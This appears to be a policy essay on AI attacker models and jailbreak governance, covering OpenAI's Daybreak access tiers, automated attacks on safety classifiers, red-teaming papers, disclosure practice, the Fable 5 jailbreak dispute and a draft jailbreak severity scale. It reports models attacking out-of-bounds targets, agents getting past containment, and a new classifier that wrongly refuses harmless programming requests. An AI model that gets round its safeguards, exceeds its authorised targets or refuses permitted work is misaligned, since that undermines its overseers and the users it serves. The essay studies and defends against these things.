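OpenAI doesn't offer GPT-Red to customers, but it offers them a different kind of offensive model. Its rules for that model are the best available guide to how vetted access might work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two levels of access for people who defend computer systems. Daybreak Blue gives them general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual outer layer of cybersecurity safeguards. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber for advanced research.

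The programme responds to a complaint about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models because the companies were trying not to give criminals the same abilities.

GPT-5.6-Cyber looks for bugs in programs and works out whether an intruder could exploit them, so it is not an attacker model. OpenAI's announcement reports no test of it against another model's safeguards.

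The best-known result comes from a test of how often each model completes high-risk security requests, such as getting around a login check:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These figures mostly measure willingness to comply. Removing GPT-5.6 Sol's outer safeguards made almost no difference, so nearly all its refusals on these requests must have come from its own training. OpenAI couldn't satisfy these users by switching off a filter, so it had to train a separate model. This changes the security problem because a stolen copy of GPT-5.6-Cyber would still comply with these requests, whereas a company can switch a filter back on for a customer it no longer trusts.

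Results on tests of skill were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known bugs into working attacks, and at finding new bugs and judging how serious they were. It did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to it sometimes writing shorter reports. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol did best and used less text when both models had 300 turns, and the gap narrowed at 600. The specialist is clearly not sixty times as capable, despite the gap between 95% and 1.5%, but its willingness to help would still be very useful to a criminal whom every other good model refuses.

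Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, follows the same pattern. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reports that the security company Irregular found it broadly comparable to GPT-6 Astra, but stronger on long tasks with many steps. The improvement from one general model to the next was much larger. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 34. Rules that covered only specialist models would therefore miss much of the danger.

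Attacker models also help defenders find flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system. An early campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity, and Mozilla has since fixed many of them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that there is a limited "defender's window" for this work before the same abilities become widely available. If that is right, every month spent waiting for approval leaves defenders less time to find and fix flaws.

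Vetted access also tends to widen. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, says that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because it feared misuse. OpenAI rates the model Critical, the top level of its cybersecurity risk scale, but plans to offer it to everyone in the Daybreak Red tier within weeks. OpenAI also began opening the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to the whole tier on the day GPT-6 Cyber launched.

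Other developers have made similar choices. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, and Anthropic reorganised its verification programme into three levels of access. Sometimes a government takes part in the decision. *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to a small vetted group at the US government's request.

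### What Daybreak's rules could teach

OpenAI's access rules are fairly strict. It verifies applicants' identities, restricts what they may use the models for, monitors them and makes them attest that their work is lawful. Since September 1, 2026, it has required individual users to have hardware security keys, small devices that make it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password. By default, it accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber through its programming interface only from approved networks.

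Customers are mostly responsible for isolating the models. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that they run the models away from live systems and the open internet and regularly test whether that separation holds. It also "strongly encourages" a mode in which a program reviews risky actions before the model carries them out. OpenAI and Anthropic have both failed to contain models in their own tests, so it seems optimistic to expect every customer to do better. A developer that rented out an attacker model could avoid relying on customers by hosting the whole test itself.

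*为了「自我锤炼」，OpenAI 造了一个攻击力极强的「AI 黑客」*, an article from the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, similarly criticizes OpenAI's precautions as the industry's usual measures of permissions, isolation and monitoring. It points out that OpenAI's agents had got past such barriers at Hugging Face only weeks before. It also reports the objection that defenders and criminals need almost exactly the same abilities, so the same model can serve either, depending on who uses it.

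OpenAI has since made progress on the first of these problems. It trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised, then tested it on hard assignments surrounded by other services that were deliberately easy to break into. GPT-6 Cyber attacked something out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With safety instructions added, the testers saw no violations.

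However, the training does little to distinguish defenders from criminals. A model that stays within the limits its user sets will do the same for a criminal, attacking only the bank the criminal names. OpenAI still has to find out whether the user has the right to target that bank.

An attacker model would be easier to restrict to authorized targets than a tool for hacking software. Vulnerable software can be anywhere, but testers normally reach a commercial chatbot or agent through an account. The attacker model's developer could require the target's owner to confirm permission through that account, and could block the attacker model from sending messages anywhere else. This check would not work if the target were a downloadable model, which anyone can run without an account.

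OpenAI lets security firms and consultancies, including Accenture, IBM and PwC, use its models on their clients' systems, but the clients never get access to the models, according to 鞭牛士's *OpenAI发布ChatGPT 5.6 Cyber版本* (2026). The partner agrees the limits of each job with the client and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. The same arrangement for an attacker model would let thousands of companies have their agents tested while only a few dozen firms could run the attacker. But those firms would have to vet their own staff carefully, and vetting can fail badly, as it did with the outside vendors that Anthropic used for contractors.

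Renting out an attacker model would also give customers its attacks, which someone could use to train an imitation. A developer could reduce this risk by limiting the number of attacks each customer receives, or by describing the weakness without giving the exact text of the attack. Without the text, customers would find it harder to confirm that they had fixed the problem, so the developer would need to rerun the attack for them.

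### Held by a public body

The UK AI Security Institute develops its own attacks and works with companies on defences against them. Its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers also beat one of OpenAI's. This illustrates the main advantage of a public body, which can test several companies' products with the same attacker and compare the results. A company has little reason to publish such a comparison if its own product does badly.

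The institute can also get information that companies wouldn't give a customer. Anthropic supplied the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with early versions of its classifiers, details of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. The two sides were in touch daily at important moments. The government testers built an automated system that turned a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards.

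All this cooperation was voluntary. A company that disliked the results could presumably give the testers less access next time, and a public body that depends on companies' goodwill may be slow to criticise them. Such a body would also struggle to match the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-Red, so it might have a weaker attacker model than the companies it was checking.

The other objection is that a government's intelligence services may want to use a weakness found by an attacker model, while its safety institute would want it repaired. There is a precedent in ordinary software. The US National Security Agency had a way of breaking into Windows computers, and in April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it along with other stolen tools. The following month, this method helped the WannaCry attack spread around the world and disrupt British hospitals. Microsoft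 had issued a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

A public body would therefore need a firm rule to report every weakness to the affected developer, and enough independence from the intelligence services to follow it. It would also need good containment, because the institute's tests led to unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### Released openly

"Open" can mean several different things. The table lists what has come out for some of the attackers and tools discussed so far.

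| Attacker or tool | What came out | What a user still needs |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Code, including ready-made attack prompts | A target |
| PyRIT | Code | A target, and a model to write new attacks |
| HackAgent | Code | A target and an attacker model |
| NVIDIA's trained attacker | A paper | Working training code, hardware and time |
| GPT-Red | A paper with a few sample attacks | A very large training run and strong defenders to train against |

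None of these releases included the weights of a trained attacker. Padmakumar and colleagues announce no release of weights or code in the main text of their paper on the NVIDIA attacker, but they describe its training in nearly enough detail for others to repeat it. The starting model is public, and they give the learning method, the software and the exact reward for each outcome.

Someone who followed it could expect a useful but not overwhelming attacker. On goals like those in training, the best version succeeded in 85% of attacks, compared with about 34% for the untrained model. On unfamiliar goals, the best result for any trained version was about 38%, compared with about 21% for the untrained model. These tests targeted small models, so the success rates against a leading commercial product would probably be much lower.

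Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could help attackers as well as defenders, but believe that awareness and access to tools do more good than harm. The case is strong for code like garak's, because a small company can run it without anyone's approval and researchers can check how it works. HackAgent, developed by the AI Security Lab at the Italian research institute AI4I, let people outside Anthropic test the company's models and publish what they found.

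Releasing the weights of a strong attacker would be a much bigger step, because nobody could undo it. OpenAI can close the account of a vetted user who turns out to be a criminal, but if a downloadable attacker works better than its makers expected, they can only warn people. A sensible rule would be to release an attacker openly only after its developers have tested it on a wide range of current products and found that it adds little to what free tools already do. By then it would be less useful for finding new weaknesses, but students and small companies could still learn from it.

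### How developers protect these models

Developers have disclosed some of what they do to protect attackers and reduced-safeguard models:

- OpenAI keeps GPT-Red apart from the models it deploys. It also has access controls, monitoring and a programme to detect threats from insiders.
- For Daybreak, OpenAI verifies users, requires hardware keys for individual accounts and monitors use.
- Anthropic has improved its containment and monitoring since the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, and has drawn up practices for outside evaluators, as Anthropic announced in August 2026.

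Those incidents show that monitoring can miss a serious problem for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that it is standard to run such tests without a model's cybersecurity safeguards, and that all four incidents happened in environments built by the same outside partner. One dated from January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August because its first search had missed a set of records. It then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. That search was thorough, but the January incident had gone unnoticed for seven months, and a thief or a dishonest employee would need less time than that to misuse an attacker model.

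In its account of GPT-Red, OpenAI leaves out a lot that would help outsiders judge the risk. It doesn't say how many people can run the attacker, or whether the records of successful attacks get the same protection as the weights. It also doesn't say whether it has deleted the weaker attackers it trained before GPT-Red. An old attacker might be less closely guarded but still work well against products whose makers never trained on its attacks.

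Other documents have similar gaps. The Daybreak announcement doesn't give the number of applicants OpenAI has approved, turned down or later removed. Anthropic's description of its work with government testers mentions that the testers received completely unprotected models, but not how they had to store or isolate those models.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of a security system would help a thief. But a thief would learn very little from the number of authorised users, or from a statement that an outside auditor had inspected the system. A developer could also promise to tell other companies if somebody stole its attacker model, which would require no action unless a theft happened.

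### Metasploit and dangerous pathogens

People who favour wide access often compare attacker models to the hacking tools that defenders already share. The best-known of these tools, Metasploit, is a free collection of working attacks on software, first released in 2003. Criminals use it too, but security teams rely on it to show which bugs an intruder could exploit. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that computer security has long used offensive methods for defence, while most AI developers have avoided them. The paper appeared in February, before GPT-Red and Daybreak Red, and its criticism is less true of the leading companies now.

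People who favour tight restrictions may compare attacker models with research that makes pathogens more dangerous. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board at first asked the journals to leave out important details, but both papers eventually appeared in full. The US government paused funding for such research in 2014. When it lifted the pause in 2017, it required a special review before funding the riskiest projects.

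Whether either comparison fits depends on how fast defenders can repair the weakness and how easily somebody can copy the danger.

| | Speed of repair | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Metasploit | Often a repair exists already, though users may take months to install it | Anyone can download it |
| Enhanced pathogen | The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months, and much longer to reach most of the world | A sample multiplies by itself, but making one from a paper takes a laboratory and skill |
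| Attacker model | Hours or days for some classifier changes, perhaps months for retraining, and no way to recall downloaded models | Anyone with the weights can copy them exactly, but rebuilding a strong attacker is expensive |

Metasploit is a good comparison for garak and other collections of known attacks. Defenders have usually had a chance to prepare for those attacks, and keeping them secret would mostly inconvenience honest users. GPT-Red is less like Metasploit because it finds attacks that defenders haven't seen. It is closer to a program that discovers new flaws in Windows every day, which few people would want released publicly.

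Retraining a model usually only makes attacks succeed less often, whereas properly fixing a software bug stops the attacks that depend on it. The class of attack that GPT-Red's early version found still sometimes works on GPT-5.6. However, a company that runs its own model can update it for every user at once, without waiting for them to install anything.

Comparing an attacker model to a pathogen exaggerates most of the danger. An escaped virus can spread without anyone's help, but somebody has to run a stolen attacker model for it to do harm, and a developer can often respond within days. The comparison is apt when the model is good at getting past safeguards against biological weapons. The developer might repair its classifier in an afternoon, but that would be too late if somebody had already used an answer that got through to make a weapon. Anvil's records of successful attacks on biological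 safeguards therefore need stricter protection than its records of how to get cheap drinks from a vending machine.

The American review in biology is also a useful example because it takes place before the government funds an experiment, and the scientists who want to do the work don't make the final decision. OpenAI's announcement mentions no outside review before the company trained GPT-Red. A similar review could consider, while the plan is still easy to change, which targets the attacker will train on and who will be able to run it.

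### What the law requires

Current rules encourage developers to attack their own models, but contain hardly anything about the attackers.

The most direct requirement is in Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must carry out and document adversarial testing, using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and must protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. If attacker models like GPT-Red come to count as the state of the art, a company without one might struggle to comply, so the Act could increase demand for attacker models.

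It is less clear whether the Act covers GPT-Red itself. The Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product. OpenAI could argue that GPT-Red is internal, but a regulator could answer that it was essential to making GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells.

California's SB 53 probably comes closer to covering an attacker model. It requires large developers to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased frontier models and how they manage catastrophic risks from using them internally. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning, so an attacker built on a leading model would probably qualify. But a developer can meet these requirements by describing its security in general terms, without mentioning that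 it has an attacker model.

New York's RAISE Act will require published safety frameworks from January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Neither law is specifically about attacker models, but an auditor could reasonably ask to see how a company stores them.

Under the voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The reported commitments don't single out attacker models, but the standards could easily cover them by requiring a list of everyone with access, protection for attack records as well as weights, and prompt notice to other developers after a theft.

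### Outside testing without the best attackers

If only developers have the strongest attacker models, independent testers may find fewer weaknesses than the companies they are supposed to check. Their work is already getting harder. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a company that runs public competitions to make AI models break their rules. The best performer on its original platform was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

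Gray Swan responds partly by training beginners and partly by varying access with the risk. Its public contests use models with their safeguards on. A person has to direct each agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that is misbehaving. It also tests its simulated environments for ways agents could escape before using them. For some private contests, developers supply models without safeguards, and only vetted people who have signed nondisclosure agreements can take part. The same distinction could work for attacker models, with simple ones for the public and stronger ones for vetted testers in a closed environment.

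A developer that won't lend its attacker model can still give testers better access to the target, as Anthropic did for the government testers. With that access, testers using a weaker attacker might find flaws that a stronger one would miss without it.

Testers could also direct the developer's attacker without having a copy of it. An independent group would choose the goals, the target and the number of attempts. The developer's staff would run the attacker and hand over every record, including the failures. Since a company could quietly run a weaker version, the testers could check by having the attacker also target an older model with weaknesses that they knew about but the developer did not. If the attacker missed most of those, the testers would have good reason to doubt a clean result on the new model.

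## What to publish about the attacks that are found

The attacks a company's attacker model finds can get out even if nobody outside the company ever runs the model. Researchers publish them in papers, testers send them to other developers, and someone may leak the logs. Publishing too much gives criminals attacks they couldn't have found themselves, but withholding too much leaves other developers exposed to the same weaknesses and prevents outsiders from checking the company's claims.

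### Five kinds of output

A developer or researcher can publish some of what an attacker produces without publishing all of it.

| Output | What defenders gain | What bad actors gain |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | A way to compare products and track progress | A rough idea of which product to attack |
| General method | Enough to design a similar test | A plan that still takes skill, time and money to carry out |
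| Code | A test they can soon run on their own products | Fresh attacks on any target they can reach |
| Full transcripts | A record of where the target went wrong | The attack and, if it worked, the harmful answer |
| Working attack text | A quick check on whether a fix works | An attack they can use immediately |

Working attack text is dangerous because using it takes no skill, but it loses most of its value once the developer fixes the weakness. Someone with the code that generates attacks can produce new ones after the fix. A researcher who releases the code and withholds the text may therefore be withholding what is less valuable to attackers, especially if the code takes little compute to run.

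The subject of the attack matters as much as the kind of output. A transcript that contains accurate instructions for a biological weapon stays dangerous long after the developer has blocked the attack. Researchers can usually publish success rates safely whatever the subject, but nobody else can check a success rate without some of the other outputs.

### What three research papers held back

Mohammedalamen and colleagues, who studied attackers trained by reinforcement learning, have the strictest stated policy of the three. They attacked only small downloadable models, reported combined results and promised to leave successful prompts out of the paper. Yet in an appendix they describe one successful attack on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and quote part of it. This probably does little harm, since the target is weak and its answer was mostly advice on gun safety, but it shows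 that such a promise can have unstated exceptions.

Nellessen and Kachman, who trained the attacker Slingshot, publish full transcripts only for attacks on open-weight models, which anyone can download. They withhold the text of successful attacks on commercial services. However, attacks developed against open models can also work on commercial services. In the tests on other companies' models, Slingshot sent a single message of the kind it had learned to write against an open model, and 56% of those attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of the text in the published transcripts would therefore probably have worked on Gemini too. The 56% figure overstates the extra danger, because an untrained model with plain instructions had already succeeded in 41% of attempts.

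Nellessen and Kachman also promise to release the code and the trained attacker, which anyone could use to produce the withheld text again. Even without the trained attacker, someone could repeat the training in 156 hours on one A100 chip, for a few hundred dollars at most. Nellessen and Kachman are also vague about whom they told. In one place they promise to release everything after communicating with the models' developers, and in another they only "plan on coordinating" with them. They don't name the developers, set a deadline or explain what they would do if a company asked them to wait.

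In the third paper, *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) updated each attacker's weights during its attempts at each forbidden request. Within 120 tries, these attackers succeeded on an average of 72.4% of requests, compared with 55.9% for the same attackers without the updates. In their examples, Hu and colleagues redact operational details that would make a harmful answer easier to act on. They also promise "responsible-release practices" for components that would substantially increase the risk of misuse, but they don't identify those components. The abstract links to public code, and a reader can't tell whether they held anything back. Their targets included two commercial models, and their ethics statement doesn't mention notifying the companies that make them.

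All three papers include a statement about the risk, which is better than saying nothing. But these statements would do little to help a developer find out whether its own product was in danger. A useful statement would list each kind of output, who has it, and the date the researchers told each affected company.

### Telling the developer first

By convention, a computer security researcher who finds a new flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The deadline pressures the maker to repair the flaw, and publication encourages users to install the repair.

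This works less well for AI, partly because there may be no quick repair. Retraining can take months and, unlike most software repairs, usually leaves the attack working some of the time. The researcher and the developer would therefore have to agree on how far the attack's success rate must fall before the weakness counts as fixed.

One weakness may also affect many developers. A flaw in Windows is Microsoft's to repair, but the class of prompt injection that GPT-Red discovered works on a wide range of companies' models. The researcher then has to choose between telling one company, which leaves the others exposed, and telling all of them, which makes a leak more likely. If each of n companies has an independent chance q of leaking the attack, then

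chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each company has a 2% chance of leaking an attack, telling three companies gives about a 6% chance of a leak, and telling 30 gives about 45%. Telling the makers of downloadable models helps only with future versions, since nobody can repair the copies people already have.

A company that runs its own model can update it for everyone at once, so nobody needs to publish an attack to persuade users to install a repair. This weakens the case for ever publishing the attack's working text. A publication deadline is still useful, because a company has less reason to hurry if it knows the attack will stay secret.

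### How the UK AI Security Institute handled its attack

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* is a good example of careful disclosure. It describes an automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers that searches for text that makes a classifier treat a harmful question as harmless. The paper gives the success rates and a general account of the method, but the institute withheld some details of the algorithm, all the code, and the text of the attacks that worked on the two companies' classifiers.

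It told both companies about the attack before publishing, and both developed measures against this particular attack. They also confirmed its claims. Anthropic agreed that this was the first fully automated attack of its kind known to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers, and OpenAI agreed that it was the first to beat the GPT-5 classifier without starting from attacks written by people. This partly solves the problem of checking a result that nobody else can repeat. The companies had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own products, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence.

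Describing the method in general terms seems to have revealed little that a criminal could use quickly. A researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. The attack was cheap to run, but it needed 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers (about $330) and 800,000 against OpenAI's (about $210). The OpenAI tests also used accounts that the company had agreed not to ban. An ordinary customer would probably have lost access long before finishing.

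UK AISI also acknowledges that no single fix will be enough. The attack is a general method of searching for weaknesses, so it may find them in an improved classifier too. The institute recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. That advice is useful to any company with a classifier, which is a good reason to have published something. But the institute mentions giving advance notice only to Anthropic and OpenAI, so other developers with similar defences may have learned of the attack only when it was published.

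### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a private report of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict two AI models within days. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which was meant for the general public, on June 9. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

The first dispute over a jailbreak began almost immediately, when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions and obtained information on subjects including hacking and explosives. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company argued that Pliny had overcome the model's conversational refusals but not the separate classifiers, that some of the answers came from a different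 model, and that the rest was already public. If refusal training counts as a safeguard, getting past it is a jailbreak, but a jailbreak that yields nothing new is not serious. The two sides argued about what counts as a jailbreak when they could have discussed how much harm the answers could do.

The second argument had much larger consequences. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed the events for Fortune in *The week that changed AI*. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get information from Fable 5 that could help in a cyberattack, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials on another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's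 Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies had also called officials by Friday morning.

At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. The official letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use either model without permission, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer whose script tried Fable 5 every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

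Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for and address security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use.

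### What each side said

Officials described the controls as a last resort. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said in a public post that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model (summarised in Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Fox Business). Another source told Axios that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the weakness or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

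In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify recalling a product. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few simple, already known flaws that other public models could find too. It also complained that the government's letter gave no details of the threat.

Later tests supported the company on this point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an intruder could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with access to Amazon's report could repeat them.

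Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report unpaid at Anthropic's invitation. She concluded that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day, and that the government's response was far out of proportion. Her outside opinion is useful, although Anthropic chose whom to ask.

Some of the facts are still in dispute. One source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Fortune later reported that the subject came up almost by accident. Semafor reported that officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, which would have made the problem much more urgent. But the evidence for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Anthropic and the government were also already fighting over military use of Anthropic's models,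 though Sacks denied any connection.

The two sides could have agreed on all the facts and still had much of this disagreement. Officials were concerned that a safeguard on a very capable model had failed. Anthropic accepted that the technique had got Fable 5 to do something its classifiers were set to block, but the task was one of the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a safety margin. A safeguard can fail without leading to much harm, and the two sides had no agreed way to say how serious this failure was.

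Because the jailbreak was treated as serious, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic maintains, its customers are putting up with those extra refusals for very little protection.

### A draft scale from 0 to 4

Anthropic responded by proposing a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with hacking. It is drafting the scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Whoever assesses a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

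- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is the number of different offensive tasks on which the same technique works.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level of 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each level were four times as serious, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

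On a scale of this kind, adding the scores makes sense, because it amounts to multiplying the dangers. Suppose that each point on any axis multiplies the danger by b, and call the four scores g, r, w and d. Then

danger ∝ b^(g + r + w + d) = b^g × b^r × b^w × b^d

A jailbreak that gives attackers a large new ability and works on many tasks is therefore much worse than one that does only one of these. The scores are added together unless the capability gain is zero, in which case the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

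Reviewers may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, if no repair was likely soon, or if the jailbreak could be combined with another unfixed weakness. The rule stops a company from calculating a high level and then reducing it, but gives less protection against a company that scores the axes too low.

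### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free program that a huge number of other programs use to record their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over other people's computers remotely.

If somebody had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had an unguarded way into computers around the world. The other three scores would then have added to the total. If somebody jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find the same flaw, the capability gain is zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The scoring stops there, and the jailbreak gets level 0.

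The model does the same thing in both cases, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed. Software flaws are usually scored differently. Log4Shell still has a basic severity of 10 out of 10 because that score describes how much damage the flaw can do on a computer that still has it, whereas Anthropic's scale measures how much the jailbreak adds to what people can do with other tools. The rule against lowering a level applies only within one assessment, so a new assessment can still change the level based on the tools that exist at the time.

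Scores can therefore fall quickly when AI is improving quickly. A jailbreak that unlocks a rare skill in June may add nothing by December if a downloadable model has gained the same skill. Publication can raise a score. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, but it would get the full score as soon as somebody posted it online.

### Where the scale falls short

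Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and accepts that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect. One weakness is that very different jailbreaks can get the same total, as in this invented example:

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with one kind of attack, hard to use and secret | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
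| Slight help for beginners, easy to use and fairly well known | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A government would worry much more about the first if a hostile state might find it. Reviewers could raise its level but could not lower the second, so the levels would tend to rise over time.

Attacker models make discoverability harder to judge. The draft gives a zero to a technique that takes months of specialist work to find, but in one or two days Anvil matched or beat what human testers had found over weeks or months. Secrecy is also not a reliable sign that a technique is hard to find, since other researchers separately found the class of injection that GPT-Red had discovered. The assessors should ask how long a good attacker model would take to find the technique, which the developer could often measure by running its own attacker model.

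The scale also leaves out much of what attacker models find. It covers only hacking, so a jailbreak that gets answers about biological weapons would need a different version. It doesn't suit prompt injections either, because someone who tricks an agent into forwarding a private file gains no expertise. The seriousness of a prompt injection depends on how many people use the agent and what it can access.

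Rating a jailbreak level 0 because it adds no capability could hide a future risk. A universal jailbreak that works on a model no better than the free alternatives adds nothing today, but the same technique might also work on the company's next model, which could be far more dangerous. A developer would be wise to fix such a jailbreak before the next launch, whatever its level.

The Fable 5 jailbreak would be a hard test of the scale. On Anthropic's evidence, weaker models did equally well, so the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak would get level 0. Officials might object that Amazon's researchers had used code with known flaws or flaws they had planted, so the result doesn't show what Fable 5 could have found in harder code. To be fair, assessors would have to try the technique on harder problems before scoring it. Even with this disagreement, using the scale would have been better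 than what happened, because both sides would have been arguing over an experiment they could run together.

It also matters who runs the experiment, because Anthropic proposed the scale after a damaging dispute, and by Anthropic's own evidence the scale would have cleared it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the obvious independent assessor. It has already tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

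Agreeing on a jailbreak's severity level would not settle how to respond to it. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. But the draft doesn't specify when a government should step in, or how long a company should have to fix a jailbreak at each level. If the two sides had agreed in advance that a low-level jailbreak had to be fixed within 30 days and a critical one meant immediate suspension, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running while they tested Amazon's claim, or would have known why it had to stop.
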